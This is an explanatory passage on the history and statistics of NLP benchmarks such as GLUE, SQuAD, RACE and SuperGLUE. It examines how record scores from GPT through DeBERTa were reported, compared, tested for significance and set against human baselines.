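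An ensemble usually averages its models' predictions. If three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 that "The ferry left on time" contradicts the sentence about the fog, the average is 0.6, so the ensemble answers correctly although the third model alone would not. Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* reports that ensembles worked better when each model was pre-trained separately, but that models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained copy still did substantially better together than alone.

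Combining several models can raise a score by more than the margin between one record and the next. An ensemble of seven BERT models raised the F1 on SQuAD 1.1's development set from 90.9 to 91.8. ALBERT's ensemble scored 92.2 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set, against 90.9 for the single model. However, an ensemble runs every question through all its models, so seven models of the same size take about seven times the computation of one.

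For the same model, papers from this period often report development scores from single models, which show how one pre-trained model compares with another, and test scores, which often come from ensembles and show how high the team could get on the leaderboard.

Some teams could not get a test score for their largest or latest model. SQuAD's organisers run each entry on their own machines, which were not powerful enough for the largest version of T5, so the T5 paper gives only development scores for SQuAD. The *XLNet* team (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) waited more than a month for a SQuAD 1.1 test result for their latest model and published the score of an older version instead.

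### Record scores from GPT to DeBERTa

The sequence starts with GPT, which OpenAI released in June 2018. GPT learned to predict each word from the words before it. BERT followed in October and learned to predict missing words from the words on both sides.

XLNet, from June 2019, was an attempt to combine the two approaches by predicting words in varying orders. Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference from BERT with the phrase "New York is a city". If BERT has to fill in both "New" and "York", it predicts each without knowing the other. XLNet can predict "New" first and then use it to predict "York".

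In July 2019, RoBERTa returned to BERT's method of predicting missing words. ALBERT, which shares parameters across layers, followed in September. In October, Google published T5, which has up to 11 billion parameters and treats every task as generating text. It answers an entailment question by writing a word such as "entailment".

In June 2020, He, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced *DeBERTa*, which gives each word one vector for its content and another for its position, so that the model can weigh the two separately. They point out that "deep" and "learning" are much more strongly connected when next to each other than when in different sentences.

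The table marks each score as coming from a single model or an ensemble, and from the development set ("dev") or the test set.

| Model | First published | GLUE | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | RACE (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | June 2018 | 72.8 (single, test) | – | 59.0 (single, test) |
| BERT | October 2018 | 80.5 (single, test) | 83.1 (single, test) | 72.0 (single, test) |
| XLNet | June 2019 | 88.4 (ensemble, test) | 89.1 (single, test) | 81.7 (single, test) |
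| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 88.5 (ensemble, test) | 89.8 (single, test) | 83.2 (single, test) |
| ALBERT | September 2019 | 89.4 (ensemble, test) | 90.9 (single, test); 92.2 (ensemble, test) | 86.5 (single, test); 89.4 (ensemble, test) |
| T5 | October 2019 | 90.3 (single, test) | – | – |
| DeBERTa | June 2020 | 90.0 (single, dev, without WNLI) | 90.7 (single, dev) | 86.8 (single, see below) |

BERT's RACE score comes from another team, which fine-tuned the released model on RACE. XLNet's SQuAD 2.0 score relied on extra question-answering data, whereas RoBERTa's used only SQuAD's own training set. T5 scored 89.7 on the leaderboard in December 2019, and the 90.3 comes from a later version of its paper. The DeBERTa paper labels the model's RACE score as a development result but lists it beside other models' test scores.

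On the SQuAD 2.0 development set, a single DeBERTa model scored 90.7, half a point above a single ALBERT model's 90.2. The table also lists 92.2 for ALBERT, but the labels show that this is an ensemble's test score, so it is not directly comparable with DeBERTa's 90.7. DeBERTa also needed about a quarter of ALBERT's computation, by He and colleagues' estimate.

Comparisons can also be wrong because a team reports a rival's score incorrectly. The DeBERTa abstract lists RoBERTa's development score on SQuAD 2.0 as 88.4, which gives DeBERTa a lead of 2.3 points. A table later in the paper lists the correct score, 89.4, which reduces the lead to 1.3 points.

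The GLUE comparison in the same paper has a similar problem. It lists RoBERTa's QNLI score as 93.9, which came from an earlier version trained on less text. The final version scored 94.7. The table also gives DeBERTa's average across the eight tasks as 90.0, but the correct average is 89.9. Correcting both errors reduces DeBERTa's average lead over RoBERTa from 1.2 points to just under 1.

Lan and colleagues made a larger mistake in the ALBERT paper, which lists BERT's SQuAD 2.0 test score as 89.1. That was XLNet's score, and BERT's was 83.1. A competing model's score is therefore worth checking in the paper that first reported it.

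### ALBERT's claim about RACE

Lan and colleagues open the ALBERT paper with the progress on RACE. The best accuracy was 44.1% when the test appeared in 2017, and their system reached 89.4%, which they call "a stunning 45.3% improvement". The difference is 45.3 percentage points, which is a 103% increase over the original score.

Most of the rise came before ALBERT. The steps below add up to the full 45.3 points:

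| Step | RACE accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Best system in 2017 | 44.1 | – |
| GPT | 59.0 | 14.9 |
| BERT | 72.0 | 13.0 |
| RoBERTa | 83.2 | 11.2 |
| ALBERT, single model | 86.5 | 3.3 |
| ALBERT, ensemble | 89.4 | 2.9 |

Lan and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to pre-trained models in general, which fits these figures. Their claim about their own contribution is less well supported, because the 6.2-point lead they report over RoBERTa compares their ensemble with a single RoBERTa model. The lead between single models is 3.3 points, and the other 2.9 come from combining models.

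A fairer comparison is with DCMN+, the best earlier ensemble on RACE, which scored 84.1. The single ALBERT model beat it by 2.4 points and ALBERT's ensemble beat it by 5.3, so ALBERT did set a record on RACE by a clear margin, though one smaller than 6.2 points.

Lan and colleagues reported that ALBERT beat XLNet by 7.6 points on RACE, of which 2.9 again came from the ensemble. Yang and colleagues then retrained XLNet with RoBERTa's training settings, and its RACE score rose from 81.7 to 85.4, only 1.1 points below the single ALBERT model. They left ALBERT out of their tables because it uses so much more computation that they thought a comparison would show little.

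### How much came from data and longer training

XLNet's improvement after retraining suggests that some of the gains credited to new methods came from more training. Liu and colleagues tested this directly by keeping BERT's architecture and gap-filling task while increasing the training in stages. The table shows single-model scores on the development sets. A sequence is one stretch of training text.

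| Model | Amount of text | Sequences processed | MNLI (accuracy) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 16 GB | 256 million | 86.6 | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa, similar text | 16 GB | 800 million | 89.0 | 87.3 |
| RoBERTa, more text | 160 GB | 800 million | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa, longer training | 160 GB | 2.4 billion | 90.0 | 88.7 |
| RoBERTa, longest training | 160 GB | 4 billion | 90.2 | 89.4 |

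The largest gain on MNLI, 2.4 points, came without any substantial change in the training text. Liu and colleagues describe this step as controlling for training data, but RoBERTa was trained for longer than BERT. It processed about three times as many sequences, and they were longer. To save time, Devlin and colleagues used sequences of 128 tokens (words or word fragments) for nine-tenths of BERT's training, while RoBERTa used sequences of up to 512 tokens throughout. RoBERTa may therefore have processed about ten times as many tokens as BERT at this stage.

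Liu and colleagues had also changed the training procedure. They dropped BERT's next-sentence task, chose new gaps each time the model saw a text, and used larger batches. In tests on a smaller model, none of these changes raised MNLI accuracy by more than 0.7 points. More training therefore probably explains much of the 2.4 points, but no experiment in the paper isolates its effect.

The later stages are easier to interpret. With the amount of training held constant, using ten times as much text raised the MNLI score by only 0.3 points. Training five times as long on that larger collection raised it by another 0.9. The extra text may still have been necessary for the longer training to help, since Liu and colleagues did not report a long run on the original 16 GB. They also note that the added text was more varied, so they cannot separate the effect of quantity from that of variety.

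Lan and colleagues also found that their own larger BERT scored higher after longer training, with no change in method. It scored 86.6 on MNLI and 73.9 on RACE after 125,000 training steps, and 87.8 and 77.3 after 400,000.

ALBERT's largest model is much slower to train than BERT, so training both for the same number of steps gives ALBERT more training time. Compared that way, ALBERT led by 1.4 points on MNLI and 8.4 on RACE. Lan and colleagues also compared the models after similar training times, 34 hours for BERT and 32 for ALBERT. Both then scored 87.8 on MNLI, and ALBERT's lead on RACE fell to 5.2 points.

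### How much came from new methods

Longer training does not explain all of XLNet's gains over BERT. Yang and colleagues trained a version of XLNet on BERT's text with BERT's settings, and it still beat the best of three BERT variants, scoring 88.4 to 87.3 on MNLI and 77.4 to 75.1 on RACE.

Pengcheng He and colleagues ran a similar test with smaller models. They retrained RoBERTa on Wikipedia and books, then trained DeBERTa on the same text for the same number of steps. DeBERTa scored 86.3 on MNLI and 71.7 on RACE, compared with 84.9 and 66.8 for RoBERTa. Removing any one of DeBERTa's three main components lowered its RACE score by 1.4 to 2.4 points. The full-size DeBERTa also beat RoBERTa, although it was trained on about half as much text and half as many sequences.

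In these controlled comparisons, including ALBERT's at equal training time, each new method added 0 to 1.4 points on MNLI and 2.3 to 5.2 on RACE. Liu and colleagues' RoBERTa kept BERT's architecture but scored 3.6 points higher on MNLI and 11.2 higher on RACE. The changes in training between BERT and RoBERTa therefore raised scores more than any of the new methods did, although those methods also helped, especially with RACE's long passages.

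Even the controlled comparisons may overstate the gains from new methods, because each team tested its own method. A team knows its own model best and has more reason to tune it than to tune a rival's. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that rival methods might also improve with more tuning.

T5's developers measured the effect of scale separately from that of their other changes. Their basic model averaged 83.3 on GLUE's development sets after training on about 34 billion tokens. Training the same model on about a trillion tokens raised the average to 84.8. Their other changes, which included mixing labelled tasks into pre-training, raised it a further 1.2 points to 86.0 with the same model size and amount of training.

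Model size had a larger effect. On the GLUE test set, T5 scored 82.7 with 220 million parameters, 86.4 with 770 million, 88.5 with 3 billion and 90.3 with 11 billion. The largest model set the record, while the 770-million-parameter model scored below RoBERTa's ensemble.

### Changing the task to raise the score

Some of the increase in GLUE scores came from changes in how teams presented the tasks to their models. The rules allowed these changes, and Liu and colleagues describe theirs openly, but the changes make the scores hard to compare with BERT's.

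**Treating QNLI as ranking.** In GLUE's format, a system judges each QNLI pair of question and sentence separately. Several teams instead compared all the candidate sentences for a question and labelled only the best one as the answer. This is easier because the system only has to pick the best sentence, without deciding how good a sentence must be to count as an answer.

Liu and colleagues wrote that ranking "significantly simplifies the task". They used it for their test entry, an ensemble that scored 98.9. On the development set they judged pairs separately to allow a direct comparison with BERT, and their single model scored 94.7. The gap is also partly due to the use of an ensemble and the different items in the two sets. However, T5's largest model, which labels each pair separately, scored only 96.9 on the test set, although it beat RoBERTa on most other tasks.

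For the WNLI task in BERT's GLUE entry, Devlin and colleagues submitted the more common label for every item instead of using the model, and scored 65.1. Liu and colleagues replaced GLUE's version of the training data with one that marks the pronoun and the noun it refers to. They used a language-processing program to find other nouns in the sentence and trained RoBERTa to score the right noun above them, which restored the choice between candidates that GLUE's format had removed. The method needs examples with a correct noun, so they could use fewer than half of the training examples, but their test score was 89.0.

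T5's developers went further and did not train on WNLI. They trained T5 to write out what a marked pronoun refers to, using examples from two other collections of pronoun problems. For the sentence about the city councilmen and the demonstrators, for example, T5 was trained to write "The city councilmen". It scored 94.5 on WNLI's test set.

RTE has very little training data, while MNLI, which also concerns entailment, has plenty. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI first, then used that model as the starting point for RTE, MRPC and STS-B. Lan and colleagues did the same with ALBERT. Both teams describe their entries as "single-task" fine-tuning, which is true only of the last step. Devlin and colleagues had noticed that also training BERT on MNLI substantially improved its performance on RTE, but they left this out of their reported results.

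These changes affect the total because GLUE gives every task the same weight. RoBERTa's GLUE score was 8.0 points higher than BERT's. WNLI contributed 2.7 of those points, RTE 2.0 and QNLI 0.7, so the three tasks that Liu and colleagues handled differently account for about two-thirds of the lead. Some of the gain on RTE and QNLI would have appeared anyway, because RoBERTa was also a better model. The WNLI gain does not show an improvement over BERT, because BERT's score on that task does not reflect the model's performance.

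Teams could also add training data. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on TriviaQA, another question-answering dataset, before fine-tuning it on SQuAD 1.1, but this changed its F1 score by only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

### Compute and tuning behind the scores

Leaderboards show scores but not the computation used to produce them. Devlin and colleagues trained the larger BERT on 64 of Google's specialised chips for four days. Yang and colleagues trained XLNet on 512 such chips for five and a half days, which is eleven times as many chip-days. RoBERTa's first stage of training used 1,024 graphics processors for about a day, and the final version took five times as many training steps.

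Tuning is harder for readers to see than pre-training. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues (2019) argued that readers cannot tell from test scores which method is better unless they also know how many settings each team tried. They compared a simple statistical classifier with a neural network on film reviews, trying 50 random settings for each. With fewer than ten trials, the simple classifier had the higher expected accuracy on the development data, but with more trials the network did. Two careful teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one had more computing time.

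They proposed that papers report the best development score a team could expect after *n* trials, for each *n* up to the number it ran. The estimate uses the scores of the trials that the team has already completed:

Expected best score = Σ *v* × [P(*V* ≤ *v*)^*n* − P(*V* < *v*)^*n*]

Here *v* runs over the observed scores, and P is the share of trials that scored at or below *v*, or strictly below it, depending on the term. The bracket gives the probability that the best of *n* trials scores exactly *v*. Suppose five trials scored 80, 82, 84, 86 and 88. The expected best score is 84 for one trial, which is the average of the five, and 85.6 for two. It approaches 88 as *n* grows.

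Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is biased downward. In the example, the formula gives 85.6 because it allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Averaging the better score over all ten pairs of different trials gives 86.0. They also derived an unbiased alternative, so their criticism of the calculation doesn't weaken the case for reporting the tuning.

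Few papers fully reported how they tuned their models. Dodge and colleagues examined 50 experimental papers from a leading 2018 conference on language processing. Only 10% gave the number of trials, 8% the range of settings and 24% development scores. Dodge and colleagues also estimated that random search would take 55 trials and 18 days on a graphics processor to match the published score of BiDAF, a well-known SQuAD system from before BERT. The BiDAF paper mentions no such effort. The same researchers note that a later team reported the best of 20 or even 100 random starts to match BERT's GLUE test results.

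Missing information does not always undermine a claim. If a method with little tuning beats one with a great deal, more tuning would only increase its lead. The claim is doubtful when the winner also had the larger budget, as RoBERTa did against BERT.

*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020) argues that leaderboards helped create more accurate models at the expense of efficiency, fairness and robustness, because they reward only accuracy. It recommends that leaderboards require teams to report other figures of practical interest, so that users can rank the models by their own priorities.

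T5 has about fifty times as many parameters as ALBERT, so it appears to need far more computation to run. But ALBERT's 2019 GLUE entry was an ensemble, and T5's developers thought it probably took more computation than their single model. They wrote that ALBERT's team had combined 6 to 17 models per task. Lan and colleagues give that in the ALBERT paper as the number of candidates from which they selected the ensemble, so the ensemble itself may have been smaller. If the leaderboard had required entrants to report the computation used per prediction, readers could have compared the two entries directly.

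Dodge and colleagues themselves make part of a good reply to these objections. They credit shared test sets and public leaderboards with helping the field avoid a replication crisis like those in psychology and medicine. SentEval, the earlier collection of tests, was also created to make results comparable.

The history of RoBERTa supports this reply. Liu and colleagues could show that BERT's training had stopped too early only because BERT, XLNet and their own model had taken the same tests. Yang and colleagues then responded by retraining XLNet under RoBERTa's settings. The benchmarks gave both teams a common measure, but they needed controlled experiments to find out why one model scored higher than another.

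### Who reports these scores now

Attention moved from GLUE to SuperGLUE, a harder set of tasks released in May 2019. In January 2021, an ensemble of DeBERTa models with 1.5 billion parameters led the SuperGLUE leaderboard with a score of 90.3, slightly above the human baseline of 89.8. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that SuperGLUE might soon need harder tasks or a replacement, as GLUE had.

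GLUE is still used to evaluate small encoder models, successors to BERT that turn text into vectors for classification or search and do not write text. ModernBERT (December 2024) and NeoBERT (February 2025) both came with GLUE scores. Their developers reported results on the development sets, which they had also used to choose settings. These scores are easy to compare with RoBERTa's and DeBERTa's development scores, but they are likely to be slightly too high because they were not measured on separate test data.

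The laboratories that build the largest models no longer report GLUE, SQuAD or RACE scores when they announce a new one. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it emphasised the model's results on competition mathematics, fixing real software and answering health questions. By 2026, such announcements gave more space to long tasks that models carry out with software tools. A GLUE score in a recent paper is therefore useful mainly for comparing small encoders, provided they were tested on the same items and tuned a similar amount.

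## Checking whether a lead is real and what human level means

In September 2019, ALBERT's ensemble led RoBERTa's on GLUE by 89.4 to 88.5. This result compares two entries on one set of test items, but researchers usually want to draw broader conclusions. To claim that ALBERT would also do better on new items of the same kind, they need to know how much the scores depend on the choice of items. To claim that ALBERT's training method is better, they also need repeated training runs, because the same method produces a slightly different model each time.

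### Where ALBERT's lead came from

The table shows the scores Lan and colleagues reported for the two ensembles, with one metric per task. The last column converts each lead in accuracy into a number of test items, and is blank for three tasks whose reported scores are not accuracies.

| Task | RoBERTa | ALBERT | Lead | Lead in test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 67.8 | 69.1 | 1.3 | – |
| SST-2 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 0.4 | about 7 |
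| MRPC | 92.3 | 93.4 | 1.1 | – |
| STS-B | 92.2 | 92.5 | 0.3 | – |
| QQP | 90.2 | 90.5 | 0.3 | about 1,170 |
| MNLI | 90.8 | 91.3 | 0.5 | about 49 |
| QNLI | 98.9 | 99.2 | 0.3 | about 16 |
| RTE | 88.2 | 89.2 | 1.0 | about 30 |
| WNLI | 89.0 | 91.8 | 2.8 | 4 |

ALBERT's leads over RoBERTa on the nine GLUE tasks add up to 8.0 points, for an average lead of 0.9 points. WNLI contributes 2.8 of those points. ALBERT got 134 of its 146 items right and RoBERTa got 130, so four answers account for about a third of ALBERT's lead on GLUE, while the 1,170 extra correct answers on QQP account for less than a twentieth.

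### The standard error of an accuracy

The standard error estimates how far a score would typically move if researchers replaced the test items with others from the same source. For an accuracy *p*, written as a fraction, on *n* items:

Standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

ALBERT's accuracy of 0.918 on the 146 items of WNLI has a standard error of √(0.918 × 0.082 / 146) = 0.023, or 2.3 points. A range of two standard errors on either side of a score contains the model's accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar items about 95% of the time. For WNLI, that range is about 87% to 96%. ALBERT's 89.4% on the 4,934 questions of RACE has a standard error of only 0.4 points, so the range is 88.5% to 90.3%.

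If two systems answer separate samples of items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For ALBERT and RoBERTa on WNLI, that would be 3.4 points, which is more than the lead of 2.8 points.

### A paired test on the same items

Both systems answered the same WNLI items, which allows a more sensitive test. Items that both got right or both got wrong say nothing about which is better, so McNemar's test uses only the others. Let *b* be the number of items that only ALBERT got right and *c* the number that only RoBERTa got right:

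χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

If the systems were equally good, each of these items would be like a coin toss. A χ² above 3.84 would then occur about 5% of the time, and researchers conventionally call such a result significant. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

We can calculate from the published WNLI scores that *b* − *c* is 4, but not how often the systems disagreed. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) obtained the test predictions of ten strong GLUE models, including versions of these two, and fitted a formula for how often two models agree. For accuracies of 89.0 and 91.8, the formula gives about 12 disagreements in 146 items. ALBERT would then have been right on eight of them and RoBERTa on four, so χ² would be 16/12, or 1.3, and ALBERT's lead would be 2.7 points with a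 standard error of 2.4.

No other pattern of answers would make ALBERT's lead on WNLI significant. In the best case for ALBERT, the systems disagreed on only four items and ALBERT answered all four correctly. The χ² formula is unreliable for so few items, but if each disagreement were equally likely to favor either system, all four would favor the same one 12.5% of the time, which is above the 5% threshold for significance.

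On RACE, the single ALBERT model scored 86.5 and the single RoBERTa model 83.2. The lead of 3.3 points is close to the 2.8 on WNLI, but it represents about 163 questions. Even in the worst case for ALBERT, where the two models never missed the same question, they would have disagreed on about 1,495 questions and χ² would be 17.8. RACE asks three or four questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several of them, so the formula somewhat understates the uncertainty, though the difference is unlikely to be large enough to explain this lead.

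Whether a smaller lead on RACE is statistically significant can depend on details that papers rarely publish. ALBERT's single model beat the retrained XLNet by 1.1 points, or about 54 questions. That lead is significant only if there were fewer than about 760 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

ALBERT's overall lead on GLUE has better support than the part that comes from WNLI. ALBERT was ahead on all nine tasks, and if the two entries were equally good, one or the other would lead on all nine only 0.4% of the time. The tasks are not fully independent, because both teams started their RTE, MRPC and STS-B models from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI. Counting those four tasks as one raises the figure to 3%. QQP has 391,000 items, so the lead there is also too large to be chance. ALBERT's ensemble was therefore probably better than RoBERTa's, but the 0.9-point lead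 is a poor estimate of how much better.

### How large a gain a test can detect

A test can also be too small to detect a real improvement. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will give a significant result when a difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

Card and colleagues consider a test set of 500 items and a new model that is truly two points better than the old one. The models agree on 90% of items. Of the 50 or so on which they disagree, the new model should get about 30 right and the old model about 20, which gives a χ² of only 2.0. Card and colleagues estimate the power at about 25%, so the significance test would miss the improvement about three times out of four.

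Significant results from such a test would also exaggerate the true gain. With 50 disagreements, a model needs to win by at least 14 items, or 2.8 points, to reach significance. Reaching that margin therefore takes luck, and in simulations the significant gains averaged 1.9 times the true one. With 2,000 items, the power rises to nearly 80% and the exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1.

To see how GLUE compared, they collected 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers, most of which reported no significance test on the test set. They then estimated the smallest gain over the best model of May 2020 that each test set could detect with 80% power. The last column below adds ALBERT's leads over RoBERTa.

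| Task | Test items | Smallest detectable gain | Average claimed gain | ALBERT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 146 | 5.26 | 1.72 | 2.8 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 | – |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 | 0.4 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 | 1.0 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 | 0.3 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.3 |

On WNLI, MRPC and SST-2, the average claimed gain was well below what the test could reliably detect. Card and colleagues suggested no longer using MRPC and SST-2 to compare models. Only one of ALBERT's six leads in the table, the one on QQP, exceeds the threshold. The thresholds for a comparison with RoBERTa would be slightly higher, because the predictions of less accurate models differ more often.

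Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the 57 claims came from comparisons with adequate statistical power. The figure is rough because they had to predict both the size of each gain and how often the models agreed. They also assessed each task separately, so the figure does not apply to claims about the overall GLUE score, such as ALBERT's.

They could check their approach more directly on SQuAD 2.0, where they had agreement figures for 144 submitted systems. They compared each system with the best one before it. In 19 cases the development scores predicted enough statistical power, and 14 of those systems (74%) were significantly better on the test set. Of the other 124, only three were. A team can therefore use its development results to estimate whether the test set is likely to show a significant difference.

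### Variation between training runs

McNemar's test treats the two models as fixed, so even a significant result shows only that one trained model is better than another. Training the better model again with the same method might have produced a weaker one. Card and colleagues left this variation between runs out of their analysis because papers reported too little about it.

The T5 paper measured the variation between runs by pre-training its basic model ten times from scratch. The model's average score on GLUE's development sets had a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. With that much variation, two single runs of the same method would differ by more than 0.7 points about one time in twenty. Scores on a single small task can vary much more, because averaging over tasks evens out some of the variation.

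The ALBERT paper contains a smaller sign of the same thing. Lan and colleagues report development scores for their largest model after 125,000 training steps in two tables, and every score differs between them by 0.1 or 0.2 points, presumably because the scores come from separate fine-tuning runs. On MNLI, the model scores 88.0 in one table and 87.8 in the other. Their longer-trained model leads RoBERTa on MNLI by 90.4 to 90.2, a gap no larger than the difference between those two scores for the same model.

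To compare methods, a team needs several runs of each. If the runs of method A have a standard deviation of *s*_A over *k*_A runs, and those of method B *s*_B over *k*_B runs, then:

Standard error of the difference in means = √(*s*_A² / *k*_A + *s*_B² / *k*_B)

Suppose two teams each run their method five times on a small task, and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error of the difference between their mean scores is 0.95 points. With so few runs, the difference must be about 2.3 standard errors, or 2.2 points, to be significant at the 5% level, so a two-point lead would not be enough.

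The ALBERT and RoBERTa papers report development scores as medians of five fine-tuning runs from one pre-trained model. These medians allow for chance variation in fine-tuning but not in pre-training, which is the most expensive part to repeat.

### How people came to score 87.1 on GLUE

A human baseline is the score that people get on a benchmark under a stated procedure. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured one for GLUE by hiring non-expert online workers. For each task, the workers read short instructions and practised on 20 examples with the answers available. Anyone who got less than 65% right could not continue. Five workers then labelled each of 500 random test items, or 145 for WNLI. The majority label counted as the human answer, except on STS-B, where the human answer was the average of the five ratings.

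The workers scored 87.1 on GLUE. The best model in May 2019, a variant of BERT that the paper nicknames BigBird, scored 83.9. By July, XLNet had reached 88.4. The table gives the score for each task, averaged where GLUE uses two metrics.

| Task | People | Best model, May 2019 | ALBERT, September 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 65.4 | 69.1 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 95.6 | 97.1 |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 89.7 | 92.3 |
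| STS-B | 92.7 | 89.3 | 92.3 |
| QQP | 70.0 | 81.2 | 82.4 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 87.7 | 91.2 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 95.8 | 99.2 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 85.1 | 89.2 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 91.8 |

The human lead in May 2019 came entirely from WNLI, where the model scored 65.1, the same as a system that always gives the more common label. On the other eight tasks, the model was slightly ahead on average, 86.2 to 85.9. WNLI scores also determined when models passed the human GLUE score of 87.1. XLNet's entry scored 90.4 on WNLI. If it had scored 65.1, its GLUE score would have been about 85.6.

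ALBERT's GLUE score of 89.4 was above the human baseline, but people scored higher on five of the nine tasks. Some of those differences are small enough to be chance, given 500 items, but the 4.4-point gap on RTE is not. ALBERT's overall lead comes from QQP, MRPC and QNLI. On QNLI, people took an earlier version of the test, which was slightly harder for BERT.

People's low score on QQP may have little to do with reading ability. Nangia and Bowman struggled to write short instructions that matched the official labels, because they could not infer a simple rule for when two questions count as duplicates. Their workers had seen 20 examples, while the models had trained on 364,000. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on only 500 examples, its accuracy on QQP fell from 89.3 to 75.4, below the workers' 80.4, and its overall GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 68.5.

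They also rescored people and BERT on only the items where all five workers agreed, which should remove many unclear ones. The human lead over BERT grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. Part of that increase comes from the selection itself, since choosing items on which people agree favours people, but BERT's score also rose, from 80.5 to 83.5.

The human score also depends on who is tested. The workers scored 66.4 on CoLA. In an earlier study, five linguistics PhD students judged 200 CoLA sentences, and their majority answers scored 71.3. ALBERT's score of 69.1 lies between the two.

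### Five human scores for SQuAD

The published human scores for SQuAD range from 80.7 to 91.2 in F1:

| Whose answers counted | Test items | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker per question | Version 1.0, test | 77.0 | 86.8 |
| One worker per question | Version 1.0, development | 80.3 | 90.5 |
| Leaderboard's human entry | Version 1.1, test | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Four English speakers | 1,000 development questions | 65.0 | 80.7 |
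| Majority of several workers | Version 2.0, test | 86.8 | 89.5 |

Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated the human F1 score of 86.8 in their first SQuAD abstract by treating the second answer to each question as the human prediction and scoring it against the others. This puts people at a slight disadvantage, because a system could match any of at least three answers to each question, while the human prediction sometimes had only two to match. The human F1 score for version 1.1 is more than four points higher.

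In *NewsQA*, a paper on a similar test built from news articles, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) had four English speakers answer 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set and scored their answers against the workers' answers. The speakers got 80.7, almost ten points below the other human baseline for that set, 90.5. The best published system at the time scored 77.8, about 3 points below one human baseline and 13 below the other.

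Much of the disagreement is about where an answer begins and ends. A system trained on 87,599 SQuAD answers can learn where the workers usually start and end them, but a person new to the test has to guess.

For SQuAD 2.0, the researchers collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took the majority answer as the human prediction. On Stanford's leaderboard, humans score 89.5 F1 and the top system, from June 2021, scores 93.2. A single RoBERTa model reached 89.8 in 2019, but that lead of 0.3 is about one standard error.

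### The two human figures for RACE

RACE has a crowdworker score of 73.3% and a "ceiling" of 94.5%. Lai and colleagues got the lower figure from online workers who answered 500 of its questions and classified them by type. The workers scored 85.1% on the middle-school part and 69.4% on the high-school part, and received $0.70 or $1.00 for each passage with five questions. Lai and colleagues warned that they could not ensure that everyone worked carefully.

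The 94.5% figure for RACE is an estimate of what a perfect reader would score, not a result that people achieved on the test. Lai and colleagues checked the questions themselves and judged that 94.5% were unambiguous and had a correct answer. The figure is not a strict limit, because a perfect reader who guessed on the faulty questions would get some of them right and average about 96%.

ALBERT scored 89.4% on RACE, 16 points above the hurried online workers and 5 points below the ceiling. It passed human level if that means the workers' score. The benchmark has no score for careful adult readers or for the pupils who took the exams.

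### Saturation and SuperGLUE

A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. SST-2 was saturated by May 2020, when the best model was 97.2% accurate, with about 51 errors on 1,821 items. A new model would have had to make about 19 fewer errors, over a third of those 51, to show a reliable improvement. Some of the 51 may also have been mistakes in the labels, which a better model would not correct.

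Nangia and Bowman concluded that GLUE had little room left for improvement and that its successors should focus on learning from small training sets. They and several of GLUE's creators built SuperGLUE along these lines. It keeps the two kinds of task on which people had outscored the best model by the most, RTE and the pronoun problems behind WNLI. The new tasks include yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), questions with several correct answers (MultiRC), and judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC). SuperGLUE has eight scored tasks and two diagnostic sets.

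SuperGLUE measured human performance on most of its tasks more strictly than Nangia and Bowman had on GLUE. Workers were paid $23.75 an hour and practised on 30 examples, and only those who did at least as well as the median worker could continue. The resulting human score was 89.8.

SuperGLUE restored room for improvement only briefly. In October 2019, five months after its release, T5 raised the best score from 84.6 to 88.9, and DeBERTa's ensemble passed the human baseline in January 2021. By 2023, the human baseline ranked eighth on SuperGLUE and 23rd on GLUE. The top five SuperGLUE systems were within two points of one another on BoolQ and within 0.6 on WiC, where they scored only about 77. The top systems can therefore have similar scores even when those scores are well below 100.

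### The dispute over "superhuman" scores

Some researchers described such results as superhuman. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, argued that the human baselines were too weak to support the word. They examined SuperGLUE and SQuAD in detail and made four main objections:

- **Different items.** On seven of SuperGLUE's ten parts, people answered only a sample of the test. For BoolQ it was 100 of 3,245 questions.
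- **Different procedures.** Most baselines use a majority vote, but WiC's averages the scores of individuals, and SQuAD 1.1's relies on one worker's answer.
- **Low pay.** Workers on ReCoRD, a SuperGLUE task about news articles, earned an average of $3.60 an hour.
- **Faulty labels.** One MultiRC question asks what affects an object's motion. The official labels mark "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect.

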